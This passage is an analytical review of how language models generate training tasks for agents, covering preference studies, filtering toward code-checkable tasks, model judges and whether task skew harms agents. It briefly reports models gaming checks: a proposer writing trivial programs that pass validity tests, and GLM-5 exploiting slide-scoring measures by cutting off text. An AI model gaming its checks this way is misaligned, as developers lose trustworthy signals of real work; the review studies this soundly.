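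The study's biggest limitation is that it tested only one model, GPT-4o. That model was state of the art when Lu and colleagues registered their hypotheses, but it is now several generations old, and they call for comparisons with a wider range of models. The 74% could be very different for a current model. The abstract of *What Factors Influence Goal Setting?* reports the same lean towards mental tasks, again even when models simulated individual people. But its design and its findings about people are so similar that it may describe the same experiment, and it shouldn't count as a replication.

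The human data has limits too. Participants typed tasks into a form and didn't perform them, so the study measured what people say they would choose, which might be more sociable than what they would do in a real room. Having to supply a scoring system also pushes everyone towards games. But these limits don't easily explain why household tasks were at least six times as common among people as in either GPT-4o version, because GPT-4o also had to supply a scoring system.

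The study also did not ask GPT-4o for tasks to train an agent. A request for robot training tasks would probably produce more chores and less music. The study does show that, for at least one model and one prompt, a model's mix of responses can be very different from people's responses to the same request.

### Twenty models choose their own work

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked a different question about newer models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They tested which tasks 20 models choose when they have to do the work themselves. The models came from ten providers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two options, named one on the first line of its response, and then began the work. The researchers call these choices revealed preferences because each one had a consequence.

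**Tedium.** Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The two options in each trial were the same kind of task, but one had twice as many items. Each model did 900 trials.

Simply choosing the shorter list could reflect a dislike of long outputs, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks at the same output length. Their measure is roughly

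Δ = P(shorter | tedious) − P(shorter | creative)

averaged over the output lengths typical for that model. If a model takes the shorter list in 80% of sorting trials and 50% of metaphor trials, Δ is 0.3. Most models showed a positive gap, and it grew with capability, as measured by a composite index of benchmark scores. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation was 0.83. Among the nine that don't, it was 0.58, which could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

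Tedium may not be the cause. The tedious tasks all have one right answer per item, and the prompt told models not to show any working, so every extra item is another chance to make a mistake. That isn't true of an extra joke. A model that avoids likely errors would show the same gap. Adding tedious tasks that are nearly impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help separate the two explanations.

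**Occupations.** The researchers took 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy, and had every model choose between 720 pairs from different sectors. They then gave each task a score s, such that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B + α)/400))

where A is the option listed first and α is the model's general lean towards whichever option comes first. This correction matters a great deal. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by a factor of 257 on these tasks.

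Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest. Real estate came last, retail and finance were below average, and manufacturing and health care were near the middle. The models' sector rankings agreed only moderately, with a median correlation of about 0.53, and some pairs of models hardly agreed at all. The researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told about the limit when they chose.

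**Questions.** Models also chose between questions to answer, including 180 from the question-and-answer site Quora. They liked explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and avoided recommending products, making ethical judgements and giving answers the asker wouldn't want to hear. Nearly all the models ranked 20 synthetic "leisure" questions highest. To make these, Wang and colleagues collected what the models wrote when free to write anything, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that could have prompted each text. The result is slightly circular, since the models chose questions whose answers they already tended to write. They might also have preferred these questions partly because a language model had worded them.

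When asked to write about anything they wanted, the 20 models wrote 400 essays, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled 84% of them "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes, followed by others such as silence, stillness and the ordinary. Models that continued bare openings without a chat template had written a lot of mathematics and programming, so the subjects a model writes about most depend on how it is prompted.

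The models chose different activities when given a computer terminal, web access and "some free time". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, and ran the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models made more tool calls and covered more topics.

None of this work included a human comparison group, so it can't show that the models' choices differ from people's. Most people would also dislike sorting 160 words alphabetically. The free-time essays are abstract and solitary, like GPT-4o's living-room tasks, which is weak evidence that newer models also favor such activities.

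### Choosing a task and setting one

In these experiments, a model chooses between two tasks that somebody else wrote, then has to do the one it chose. A task generator writes the tasks itself, and another agent usually does them. These differences could easily reverse a preference. A teacher who would hate to do 50 long divisions may happily set them as homework because they are quick to write and easy to mark. Similarly, a model that avoids sorting long lists could propose thousands of sorting exercises.

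The scores above also don't measure how often a model would propose a task, only how likely it is to choose, for example, health care over real estate when shown both. A model might always rank "calm a frightened dog" above "move a mug" when shown both and still propose the mug task a hundred times as often.

A model's preferences between given options could matter more when it filters tasks by interestingness, because filtering is also a choice between options, though on another agent's behalf. An aversion to tedium could make the filter more likely to discard the repetitive wiping tasks that the household robot needs. To test whether preferences carry over, researchers could show a model the same pairs of tasks under two instructions, "pick one and do it" and "pick one for this robot to practise", and then ask it to propose tasks from scratch. If the model favours the same kinds of task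 in all three cases, choice experiments would be an easy way to predict which tasks it over-proposes as a generator.

### Text statistics or post-training?

There are at least two possible reasons GPT-4o proposes too few chores. One is reporting bias, since people rarely write about chores like folding laundry. The other is post-training, which Lu and colleagues think amplifies the tendency. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to reward answers that seem helpful or engaging, so a suggestion to rest or tidy up would score badly. The higher ratings for fun and novelty are consistent with this explanation, but they could also come from training on text whose writers were trying to be interesting.

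According to *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a model's output probabilities reflect which response would be best when it receives an instruction, and how often things appear in text when it does not. Those frequencies match the world only if the text is unbiased. A person asked how they would pass the time can truthfully write "lie on the sofa". Training a model to give good answers can steer it away from that reply, even if it is the most common one in its training data.

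The shortage of multiplayer tasks is harder to explain by reporting bias. People often write about other people, and "spoke" was far more common than "breathed" in Gordon and Van Durme's counts, so a model that copied the subjects of human text should propose too many tasks that involve other people. Post-training seems a better explanation, since chat models learn to serve one user at a time and may therefore propose tasks for one player. This is only a guess, because lists of solo pastimes could also have had an influence.

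Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that post-training deliberately made models averse to tedious work. Developers want models to do such work, and much of post-training rewards it, yet more capable models were more averse to it. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. That description is fair, but it doesn't show that the preferences came from pretraining. Post-training can have unintended side effects, and more capable models usually differ from weaker ones in both pretraining and post-training. Wang and colleagues had no base models, which have had only pretraining, and they acknowledge that they can't say which stage is responsible.

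The two causes may also work together, as they seemed to when post-training brought out a reasoning bias whose direction depended mostly on the pretrained model. To test this for tasks, researchers could repeat the living-room exercise with a base model and its chat version. The base model would need a document to continue, perhaps a page headed "What I did with the things in my living room", and the test should include several differently worded alternatives. If chores are already scarce in the base model's continuations, the pretraining text is enough to explain their scarcity. If they are common there but disappear in the chat version, post-training removed them, and a developer might get them back without changing the pretraining data.

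## Why tasks that are easy to write in code are favoured

Some tasks are much easier than others to turn into a working environment and checker, so chores could be scarce in an agent's training even if the model proposed plenty of them. This difference in difficulty can affect which domain developers choose, what the model proposes and which proposals pass testing.

### What "easy to write in code" means

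A task is easy to write in code if a program can simulate the world, the goal is a condition on the state the program records, the checker is short, and the agent can learn the task.

In RoboPlayground, Wang and colleagues define a robot task as T = (A, ρ₀, G, ℓ, V). The code has to specify the objects (A), the starting states (ρ₀) and the success test (G), while ℓ is the instruction and V is a set of paraphrases. A task without a usable A, ρ₀ or G can't enter the system, however good its instruction is.

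Putting a mug in the dishwasher meets all four conditions, but many other household tasks fail at least one.

Folding a sheet is hard to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation, but a sheet can bend anywhere, so the simulator has to track many points and the places where the sheet touches itself. This takes more computation and is harder to do accurately, but it is possible, and RoboGen did include soft materials.

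Consoling someone fails the second condition. A simulator could record what the robot says, how close it stands and whether the person stops crying, but none of these is the goal. The person might stop crying because they want the robot to leave.

Tact is different because the recorded state can contain everything needed to judge it. Suppose the robot must remind a grandfather to take his pills without embarrassing him in front of guests. Most people who read the transcript would probably agree on whether the reminder was tactful, but nobody could write their judgement as ten lines of code. For example, a program that searched for the word "please" would pass many rude sentences.

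The task of guessing the family's eight-digit alarm code fails only the last condition. The simulation and the checker each take about one line of code. But a random guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, so the agent would almost never earn a reward and would have nothing to learn from.

### How filters multiply a preference

The earlier household example had one round of testing. Most systems have several, and their effects multiply. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 tasks, of which 300 involve navigating to a place and 100 involve cooperating with a person. The first filter tests whether the simulated world runs, the second whether the checker works, and the third whether the agent sometimes succeeds. All the numbers are invented, and the pass rates are in brackets.

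| Kind of task | Proposed | World runs | Checker works | Agent sometimes succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 300 | 270 (0.9) | 243 (0.9) | 170 (0.7) |
| Cooperation | 100 | 50 (0.5) | 15 (0.3) | 6 (0.4) |

A ratio of 3 to 1 has become about 28 to 1, although no single filter favoured navigation by more than a factor of three. In general, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the two kinds' pass rates at filter i,

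final ratio = initial ratio × Π (aᵢ / bᵢ)

which here is 3 × 1.8 × 3 × 1.75 ≈ 28. To keep the original 3 to 1 among the surviving tasks, the generator would have to propose about 945 cooperation tasks alongside its 300 navigation tasks. Asking it for a few more wouldn't be enough.

Each pass rate has to be measured among the tasks that passed the previous filter. If the cooperation tasks with broken worlds are the same ones that would have had bad checkers, removing them early raises the later pass rates and the skew is smaller.

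If the archive's examples led the next batch to copy the surviving mix exactly, the same filters would raise the ratio from 28:1 to about 268:1. Real generators don't copy their archives exactly, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### Tasks that are programs from the start

*Absolute Zero* avoids most of these losses by allowing only one form of task, made up of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The solver has to work out the missing part, which may be the output, a possible input, or the program itself. When the program is missing, the solver gets some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short message from the proposer. The checkers are tiny, and the one for predicted outputs is a single line of Python that compares the prediction with the real output.

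The system accepts a proposed program only if it runs without errors, gives the same output when run twice and avoids a list of banned modules, including those for random numbers, dates and times. The researchers accept only deterministic programs "to keep the verifier simple", and say that programs with random behaviour would be worth adding later. A solver trained this way therefore never has to reason about programs with random behaviour.

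These checks also change what the proposer writes. A proposal that fails them gets a reward of −1. A valid one gets 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. The proposer therefore learns to avoid tasks that fail the checks, so its late proposals may not show what other kinds of task it leaned towards before this training. If a batch contains too few valid tasks, the system fills it with earlier ones that passed.

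According to the researchers, the proposer wrote varied programs, including ones for string manipulation, dynamic programming (solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones) and calculating a triangle's area from its sides. One program searches a list for consecutive numbers that add up to a target. These look like exercises from a programming course, which fits the idea that generators favour familiar material. But the developers asked for challenging puzzles in their instructions, and one prompt describes its task as an I.Q. test, so the resemblance could come from the prompt as easily as from pretraining.

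In one published example, the code is much simpler than the description. The proposer described a puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, which would need "deep algorithmic reasoning". But the program it wrote uses only the length of the list, so any list of the right length is a correct answer. A comment near the end describes the last step as a possible test for prime numbers, but the code leaves every number unchanged. The program still runs and always gives the same output for the same input, so it is a valid task.

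The researchers saw a similar shortcut when they tried to make tasks harder. Half the time, they asked the proposer to build a new program on top of one to three earlier ones, and they discarded any that didn't use them. The proposer often wrote programs that returned an earlier program's result unchanged. A checker can easily confirm that one program calls another, but it is much harder to test whether the new program adds anything worthwhile. The researchers suggest penalising programs whose result matches the earlier one's, which would catch this shortcut.

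Code tasks may be worth favouring if they also teach other skills. After training only on code tasks it had proposed itself, a model with 7 billion weights improved its average score on six maths benchmarks from 27.5 to 38.4, and a version specialised in code improved from 23.9 to 39.1. Six comparison models trained on human-selected code problems gained only 0.65 points on average. But most of these started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, and the standard instruction-tuned model scored 37.0 on maths without further training. The best comparison model reached 37.4, so the final scores were much closer than the gains. Maths, like code, also has answers that a program can check, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with skills that are harder to check, such as tact.

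### Game worlds and robots

In *Voyager* (2023), a language model sets goals for an agent in the video game Minecraft. Its prompt states that the ultimate aim is to discover as many diverse things as possible and become the best player in the world. It then lists the information the model will receive, such as the surrounding blocks and creatures, the time, the player's health, hunger, position and inventory, and the tasks completed or failed so far.

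The game already records almost all of this. Collecting three logs changes the inventory, but nothing on the list would show whether a house feels welcoming. The model can still suggest building such a house, but the list probably makes it less likely to. The aim of becoming the best player also favours gathering and crafting. If most of the proposals turned out to be about collecting things, the prompt alone could explain it.

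The robot systems had similar limits. The goal of a GenSim tabletop task is usually an arrangement of objects. RoboGen covered more kinds of task, but a simulator can record every step of its soup-heating example without modelling whether the soup gets warm. RoboPlayground lets people describe tasks freely, but only in a world of blocks, so the resulting tasks mostly involve stacking, ordering, grouping and aligning them.

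*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write both the training worlds and the agents' policies as Python code. The worlds were grid mazes, two-dimensional obstacle courses, and a city driving simulator. In each round, the model proposed several variants of the current world, and the system kept the one in which the existing policies did worst. The mazes grew larger and gained walls and locked doors, while the obstacle courses gained narrower passages.

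*COvolve* shows one reason why developers choose navigation tasks, though not that GPT-5.2 prefers them, because the researchers chose all three domains. The world in which every policy does worst may be impossible to complete, so the system needs a way to reject such worlds. Sygkounas and colleagues wrote feasibility checks for the mazes by hand. A program can search a maze for a route to the exit, but no comparable search can show whether a grieving person can be consoled.

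The driving simulator also contains pedestrians, so a world written in code can include people. But code can use positions alone to check whether an agent avoids a pedestrian, whereas a cooperation task needs a simulated person who has goals and reacts to the agent. Counting the tasks that mention people would therefore overstate how much practice in cooperation an agent gets.

### Terminal tasks that must be checkable

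The instructions can also require tasks to be checkable. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the GLM-5 Team at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes training a large model to write software and operate a computer. The team generated terminal tasks in two ways.

In the first, a language model brainstormed a large pool of "verifiable terminal-task drafts" from real examples of software engineering and terminal use. One agent turned each draft into a description, a self-contained software environment and test scripts. Another agent refined the results using rubrics written by people, partly to remove shortcuts that would let a solver pass without doing the work. The method produced thousands of environments, and over 90% of the software environments built correctly. This overall figure doesn't show whether some kinds of task failed more often than others.

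The second method started from web pages relevant to code. The team used a classifier to discard pages that were mostly non-technical, then kept those that suited a terminal task. An agent wrote a task from each remaining page, ran a validation script on it and revised it until it passed. Only tasks that passed entered the dataset.

The team also balanced the selected pages across topics and difficulty levels, but this couldn't bring back pages the filter had already removed. A page about planning a funeral, for example, might have inspired a useful task for an office assistant, but the filter would have discarded it as non-technical.

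Developers who want a terminal agent have good reasons to do all this, but their choice doesn't show what the language model would have proposed without instructions. The same is true of *Absolute Zero*, *Voyager* and *COvolve*. These systems are strong evidence that people and software favour tasks that are easy to write in code, but only weak evidence that the model proposing the tasks does. A pretrained model might well have picked up this preference from programming tutorials, much as models default to Python, but only proposals made in plain words could show it.

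### Do tasks improve as fast as people can verify them?

The *verifiability thesis* is the claim that AI improves at a task about as fast as people can verify attempts at it. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. If scoring is cheap, quick and accurate, developers can run more attempts and the model learns more from each one. If scoring takes an expert an hour, they can run far fewer.

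Task generators could strengthen this effect. Tasks that are easy to verify train the agent faster and pass more filters, so the agent gets more of them and improves most at the skills that were already easiest to train.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) discusses a closely related idea, the *generator-verifier gap*, which is the difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and verifying one. The gap is large for programming, since running tests is often easier than writing a correct program. It is small for arithmetic, since verifying a sum takes a model about as much work as computing it.

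One study trained a proposer and a solver on three topics, using a model with 3 billion weights, and chose the scoring method for each topic according to how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. For programming, the proposer wrote five tests for each problem, and the solver's reward was the share of tests it passed. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver answered each question several times, and the most common answer counted as correct.

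| Test set | Scoring during training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | Most common answer | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | Most common answer | 44.0% | 60.0% |
| Competition programming | Tests written by the proposer | 32.0% | 39.1% |

On a simple reading of the thesis, programming should have improved the most, but it improved the least. This doesn't refute the thesis, because the three test sets differ in difficulty, the programming solver was a different version of the model, and the proposer wrote easy exercises while the test used competition problems. The result does show that a model can improve without an independent checker.

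Rewarding the most common answer probably worked because the model was already fairly good. If a solver gets 79% of multiplications right, its most common answer is usually correct. The method also needs answers that a program can compare for equality. If a robot tried to console the same person eight times, it would probably say something different each time, so there would be no most common answer to reward. Even on code, Pu and colleagues found that rewarding agreement could make training collapse.

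The prompts restricted the proposals here too, fixing the topic but letting the proposer adjust the difficulty. The programming problems had to take a list of integers and return a single integer or another list, which makes tests easy to write. The arithmetic problems got harder mainly through more complicated expressions, from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 training steps.

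### Judges, rubrics and simulated users

A checker no longer has to be a short program, although the argument so far assumes that it does. A *model judge* is a language model that reads an attempt and scores it, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person the agent is dealing with. For the pill reminder, a simulated grandfather could reply to the robot, and a judge could apply a rubric that includes "does not mention his illness in front of the guests", so nobody would have to define tact in code.

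*GLM-5* describes a 2026 model that, after training on reasoning and agent tasks, went through a stage meant to improve its replies. The goals included better writing, role-playing and translation, and "emotional intelligence", meaning empathetic and natural responses. The rewards combined fixed rules with scores from two kinds of model. One kind scores consistently but is easier to exploit through superficial patterns, while the other, a language model that evaluates the reply, is harder to exploit but noisier. The team also included responses written by human experts, because training only on model output had made the replies verbose and formulaic.

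So developers do train on qualities that no short program can measure, but in this system that stage mainly concerned replies in conversation. The agent tasks came from software engineering, terminals and web search, and from a separate environment for making presentation slides. The agent could practise sounding empathetic without ever practising a long task in which somebody's feelings affected what it should do next.

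The slides are an intermediate case, because a program can't tell whether a slide looks good by a simple check of recorded state. The team instead had programs measure properties of the code such as spacing and colour, the sizes of elements once the slide was displayed, and visual features such as odd patches of empty space. The model learned to exploit some of these measures, for example by cutting off text that was too long, and the team had to fix the software that displayed the slides. The share of pages with the correct proportions still rose from 40% to 92%, and human evaluators preferred the new model's slides to those of an older version 67.5% of the time. With enough work, a developer can write code to score a partly subjective task, but somebody has to do that work for each kind of task.

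Model judges still seem least reliable on tasks that a program can't easily check. To test websites built by different models, the team had an agent click through each site and decide whether it met a list of requirements. On 130 requirements, the agent agreed with human experts 94% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about subjective visual quality, where a program would be of little help. In web-search tests, the results depended on the choice of judge and open models could be biased, so the team used one fixed judge from OpenAI.

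Simulated users can also make agents fail. In τ²-Bench, one of the team's tests, agents handle customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. The team had to adjust a prompt because the customer sometimes ended the conversation too early, which made the agent fail. In training, an error like this would penalise the agent for the simulated customer's mistake.

In the invented example, suppose a model judge raises the cooperation tasks' pass rate at the second filter from 0.3 to 0.8. Sixteen of the 100 tasks would then survive instead of six, and the ratio would fall from 28 to 1 to about 11 to 1. If simulated users also raised the first pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8, about 26 would survive and the ratio would be about 7 to 1. Even that is more than twice the ratio the generator proposed, because some of the tasks remain too hard for the agent to learn.

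Judges' mistakes matter most for these hard tasks. Suppose a judge misjudges 6% of successes and 6% of failures, roughly in line with the 94% agreement above. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards about 19 successes and 59 failures, so only about a quarter of the rewards are correct. If the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, 94% of the rewards are correct. A judge of this quality could therefore refine skills the agent already has, but it would be poor at teaching skills the agent has hardly practised. Short programs can be wrong too, and an audit marked most of Ivison and colleagues' terminal checkers as too weak. But a developer can repair a faulty program once, while a judge may make a new mistake on every attempt.

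## Whether a skewed set of tasks produces a skewed agent

Suppose the household robot's generator proposes few cooperation tasks and the filters remove most of them. The robot might still cooperate well, because it could have learned to in some other way. A skewed set of tasks produces a skewed agent only if four things are true of the same kind of task:

1. The generator rarely proposes it.
2. Training therefore gives the agent little practice at it.
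3. Little practice leaves the agent worse at it.
4. No other stage of training fills the gap.

Anyone making this argument has to make it separately for each kind of task, because all four statements could be true of waiting for a toddler while one is false of loading a dishwasher.

### Do rare proposals mean little practice?

The most direct evidence that generators neglect some kinds of task is the living-room study, in which GPT-4o proposed far fewer household activities than people did. But developers can override what a model would propose. Ivison and colleagues had a program pick the subject area, skills, type of user and complexity of each terminal task before Gemini 3 Pro wrote it. The model therefore didn't choose between subjects such as security and data science, but it could still have favoured some kinds of security task over others.

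The mix of tasks an agent trains on can also differ from the mix in the dataset. The same team's training runs used eight tasks per step, with 32 attempts at each. If all 32 attempts at a task earned the same reward, the program dropped the task and drew another. With the team's own dataset, Tmax-13K, it dropped about five to seven tasks per step because every attempt had failed.

This kind of sampling by learnability can shrink a skew or make it worse. Suppose the household robot has 900 tasks with solid objects and 100 with cloth, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it always succeeds at 720 of the solid-object tasks and always fails at 40 of the cloth tasks, the sampler drops those and leaves 180 and 60, a ratio of 3 to 1. If it always fails at every cloth task, it gets no useful practice with cloth. The sampler also can't choose a kind of task that isn't in the set.

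Some systems go further and generate new tasks to match the agent's level. In *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D city scenes in a game engine, and a second agent learns to find its way around them. When the second agent succeeded often enough, the system moved on to longer routes and more obstacles. After this training, the agent reached 90% success on a separate navigation benchmark, compared with 72% after training at one fixed difficulty and 50% without training. So matching difficulty to the agent probably matters a lot. But the system only varied the difficulty of navigation, and success rates at navigation can't show that an agent lacks practice at other tasks, such as carrying objects.

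### Does little practice mean less skill?

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, make the formal case that it does. They consider an agent that learns by imitating recorded attempts. For a given goal, training maximises

Σ p(σ) · Σ p(κ | σ) · log π(κ | σ)

where σ is a situation, κ a skill that the agent could apply in it, p how often each appears in the recordings, and π the agent's probability of choosing that skill. If a skill never appears, its p is zero and its term vanishes, so training never directly rewards the agent for using it.

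This is correct, but it leaves out transfer and anything the agent could do before training. A rough way to include them is

s(c) ≈ s₀(c) + Σ n(k) · T(k→c)

Here s(c) is the agent's final skill at tasks of kind c, s₀(c) is its skill beforehand, n(k) is the amount of practice at kind k, and T(k→c) is how much each unit of that practice improves c. The formula ignores diminishing returns. A neglected kind ends up weak only if s₀(c) is low and the kinds the agent did practise transfer poorly to it. T could even be negative, for example if practice with mugs teaches the robot to keep moving and so makes it worse at waiting for a toddler.

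Transfer between terminal skills can be large. After training on Tmax-13K, a 9-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, although mathematics wasn't one of the nine subject areas in its training tasks. Ivison and colleagues observed that the model had learned to use the terminal to help with geometry. As with *Absolute Zero*, these gains are weak evidence about skills that are harder to check.

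Results are more mixed when scores are broken down by type of task. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's attempts at terminal tasks. They then scored the trained models by category on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 hand-written terminal tasks. The table shows some of the results for their largest model, which has 32 billion weights.

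| Category (number of test tasks) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (24) | 5.0% | 31.7% |
| System administration (9) | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Scientific computing (7) | 2.9% | 0% |
| Model training (4) | 0% | 50.0% |
| Mathematics (4) | 0% | 0% |
| Personal assistant (1) | 0% | 100% |

Training on a type of task was a poor predictor of improvement at it. Mathematics problems were the largest single source of training data, with 162,692 examples, but the model still solved none of the benchmark's mathematics tasks. It also didn't improve at scientific computing, which had its own prompt in the task generator, but it improved greatly at model training and personal assistance, which had no such prompt.

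I wouldn't put much weight on any single row, since several categories contain only a few tasks and some may be harder than others. Also, the mathematics examples were competition-style problems, which could be quite different from the benchmark's tasks.

### Can other training fill the gap?

The more skill a language model has before this training, the less the tasks seem to matter. Ivison and colleagues applied the same recipe to models of several sizes and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. The 9-billion-weight model improved from 20.5% to 29.6%. A 27-billion-weight model from the newer Qwen 3.6 series went from 43.6% to 43.9%, well within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues attribute this small gain to how much Qwen 3.6 had already improved over the earlier series. If a set of tasks barely changes a model's overall score, a skew in that set can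 do less harm.

However, developers train terminal use heavily, so other stages are most likely to fill gaps of that kind. Other stages can also share the same skew. The empathy training in *GLM-5*, for example, was mostly separate from the agent tasks. Pretraining text might teach the household robot a good deal about reminding a grandfather tactfully, but much less about how hard to grip a wet plate. A physical skill that text leaves out and no program can easily check could go missing at every stage.

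### Thirteen datasets and one training recipe

Ivison and colleagues ran the best available test of the whole argument. They trained copies of the 9-billion-parameter model on 13 datasets with the same recipe, and for six of the datasets they also published how evenly the tasks were spread across subject areas.

Skew was measured by having Gemini 3 Pro assign each task to one of nine areas, including security, data science and file operations. In the earlier datasets, the largest area held between 34% and 95% of the tasks. Software engineering made up 95% of SWE-Smith and over 60% of both TerminalTraj and CLI-Gym. Tmax-13K was spread almost evenly across all nine areas. The balance score is 1 for a perfectly even spread and about 0.11 if every task is in one area.

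The table also gives the share of tasks that a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved on its first try, as a measure of difficulty.

| Dataset | Tasks | Made from | Balance | Solved by Gemini 3 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax-13K | 13,565 | Model's proposals | 0.997 | 49% | 29.6 ± 1.8 |
| TermiGen | 3,556 | Model's proposals | 0.646 | 57% | 21.2 ± 1.2 |
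| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | Model's proposals | 0.481 | 92% | 28.4 ± 1.6 |
| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | Code repositories | 0.363 | 54% | 15.9 ± 1.1 |
| CLI-Gym | 1,524 | Code repositories | 0.283 | 41% | 24.6 ± 1.6 |
| SWE-Smith | 59,136 | Code repositories | 0.146 | 54% | 27.3 ± 1.5 |
| No training | – | – | – | – | 20.5 ± 1.7 |

A dataset's balance didn't predict its score. The most balanced dataset scored highest, but only 2.3 points above the least balanced one, about one standard error of the difference. SWE-Smith is almost entirely software engineering, yet it produced about three-quarters of the gain that Tmax-13K did. TermiGen, the second most balanced, barely improved the model. The rank correlation between balance and score is about 0.3 across the six datasets and about −0.2 without Tmax-13K. With so few datasets, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

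The standard errors come from testing each model three times, and the team does not appear to have repeated the training. They report that training was often unstable, so a second training run on the same dataset could give a noticeably different score.

The simplest explanation is that skills transfer between areas. Fixing a bug involves reading files, running commands and interpreting errors, and an agent needs all of these to query a database or configure a server. If this is right, having little practice in an area didn't make the agent less skilled at it. The comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include scores for each area.

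### Skew from repositories and skew from models

The most skewed datasets in the table, SWE-Smith, CLI-Gym and TerminalTraj, lean toward software tasks because their developers chose to build them from existing code repositories. They are useful for testing whether a skew harms an agent, but they aren't evidence that pretraining causes one.

Endless Terminals is a better candidate for a task set skewed by a model's prior, since a model proposed its tasks. Ivison and colleagues describe them as largely about file manipulation. That could reflect the model's prior, but it could also come from the prompt, the seed topics or the filtering by difficulty. Tmax-13K is even weaker evidence about a model's prior, because a program assigned the subject areas.

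Fan and colleagues think that tasks from repositories stay narrowly within software engineering, and that lists of topics written by language models often don't match what people do. If they are right, a model's list could look well balanced and still leave out ordinary work.

### What else could explain the scores

The datasets range from about 1,500 tasks to 59,000, but the difference in size probably mattered less than it seems. A run of 500 steps with eight useful tasks per step learns from at most 4,000 different tasks, so at least 93% of SWE-Smith contributed nothing.

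Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all of Endless Terminals, but the much weaker 9-billion-weight model evidently still had something to learn from it. By the end of training, so many tasks had become too easy for the weaker model that each step needed up to seven times the minimum number of attempts to fill a batch. An easy dataset may suit a weak model quite well, which could have offset any harm from Endless Terminals' lower balance.

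Before the team repaired the faulty checkers in Tmax-13K, training on it gave a score of 27.3, the same as SWE-Smith, even though the unrepaired version sampled subject areas as evenly as the repaired one. At least in this case, repairing the checkers raised the score by about as much as the whole gap in scores between the most and least balanced datasets.

Software engineering was the largest category in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks, with 24 of 89 tasks. This favours a dataset made of software tasks. An even spread therefore isn't the right reference distribution even for this test, since Tmax-13K gives software engineering only about a ninth of its tasks. The nine areas were the ones the team had used to generate Tmax-13K, so other categories would have given different balance scores.

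An overall score can hide a severe weakness too. An agent that lost all ability at the benchmark's single personal-assistant task would lose at most 1.1 points, less than one standard error. Tasks that are hard to check, such as those that depend on somebody's feelings, are mostly missing from both the benchmark and the training data, so an agent could be badly undertrained at them without its score changing.

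### Evidence that variety helps

Two other experiments suggest that variety does matter. In one, Fan and colleagues collected command-line skills that people had written and shared online, then had the same system write tasks from three kinds of starting point: a single skill, a random combination of skills, and a sequence in which each skill leads naturally to the next. They used 3,721 starting points of each kind and trained a 32-billion-weight model on recorded attempts at the resulting tasks.

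| Starting point | Tasks unsolved in three attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 16% | 21.3 |
| Random combination | 27% | 25.8 |
| Connected sequence | 38% | 29.6 |

The recorded attempts at the connected tasks covered 31% more distinct pairings of situation and skill than those at the single-skill tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute the better scores to this diversity. But the connected tasks were also harder, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

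*SIMWORLD STUDIO* varied the number of generated training scenes from 1 to 30 while keeping the total at 200 practice episodes. Success in unseen scenes rose with the number of scenes, by 5.5 percentage points for a 27-billion-parameter model. Since the amount of practice stayed the same, the variety of scenes probably accounts for the gain.

In household terms, this is evidence that a robot should practise wiping counters in 30 kitchens rather than one. Every task in the experiment was a navigation task, so the result isn't evidence about a robot that practises only wiping and never folding. The agent also learned by storing written lessons from earlier episodes, without any change to its weights, and variety could affect reinforcement learning differently.

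### Measuring each kind separately

None of these experiments changes the share of one kind of task while holding everything else fixed, then tests the agent on that kind separately. The generator behind Tmax-13K would make this fairly easy. Researchers could train one copy of a model on all nine subject areas and another on all but security, with the same number of tasks and matched difficulty and checkers. If the second copy scored lower on security but not elsewhere, the missing practice would be the likely cause. If the two copies scored the same, transfer or earlier training must have made up for the missing practice. Repeating the experiment with a stronger starting model would help show which.

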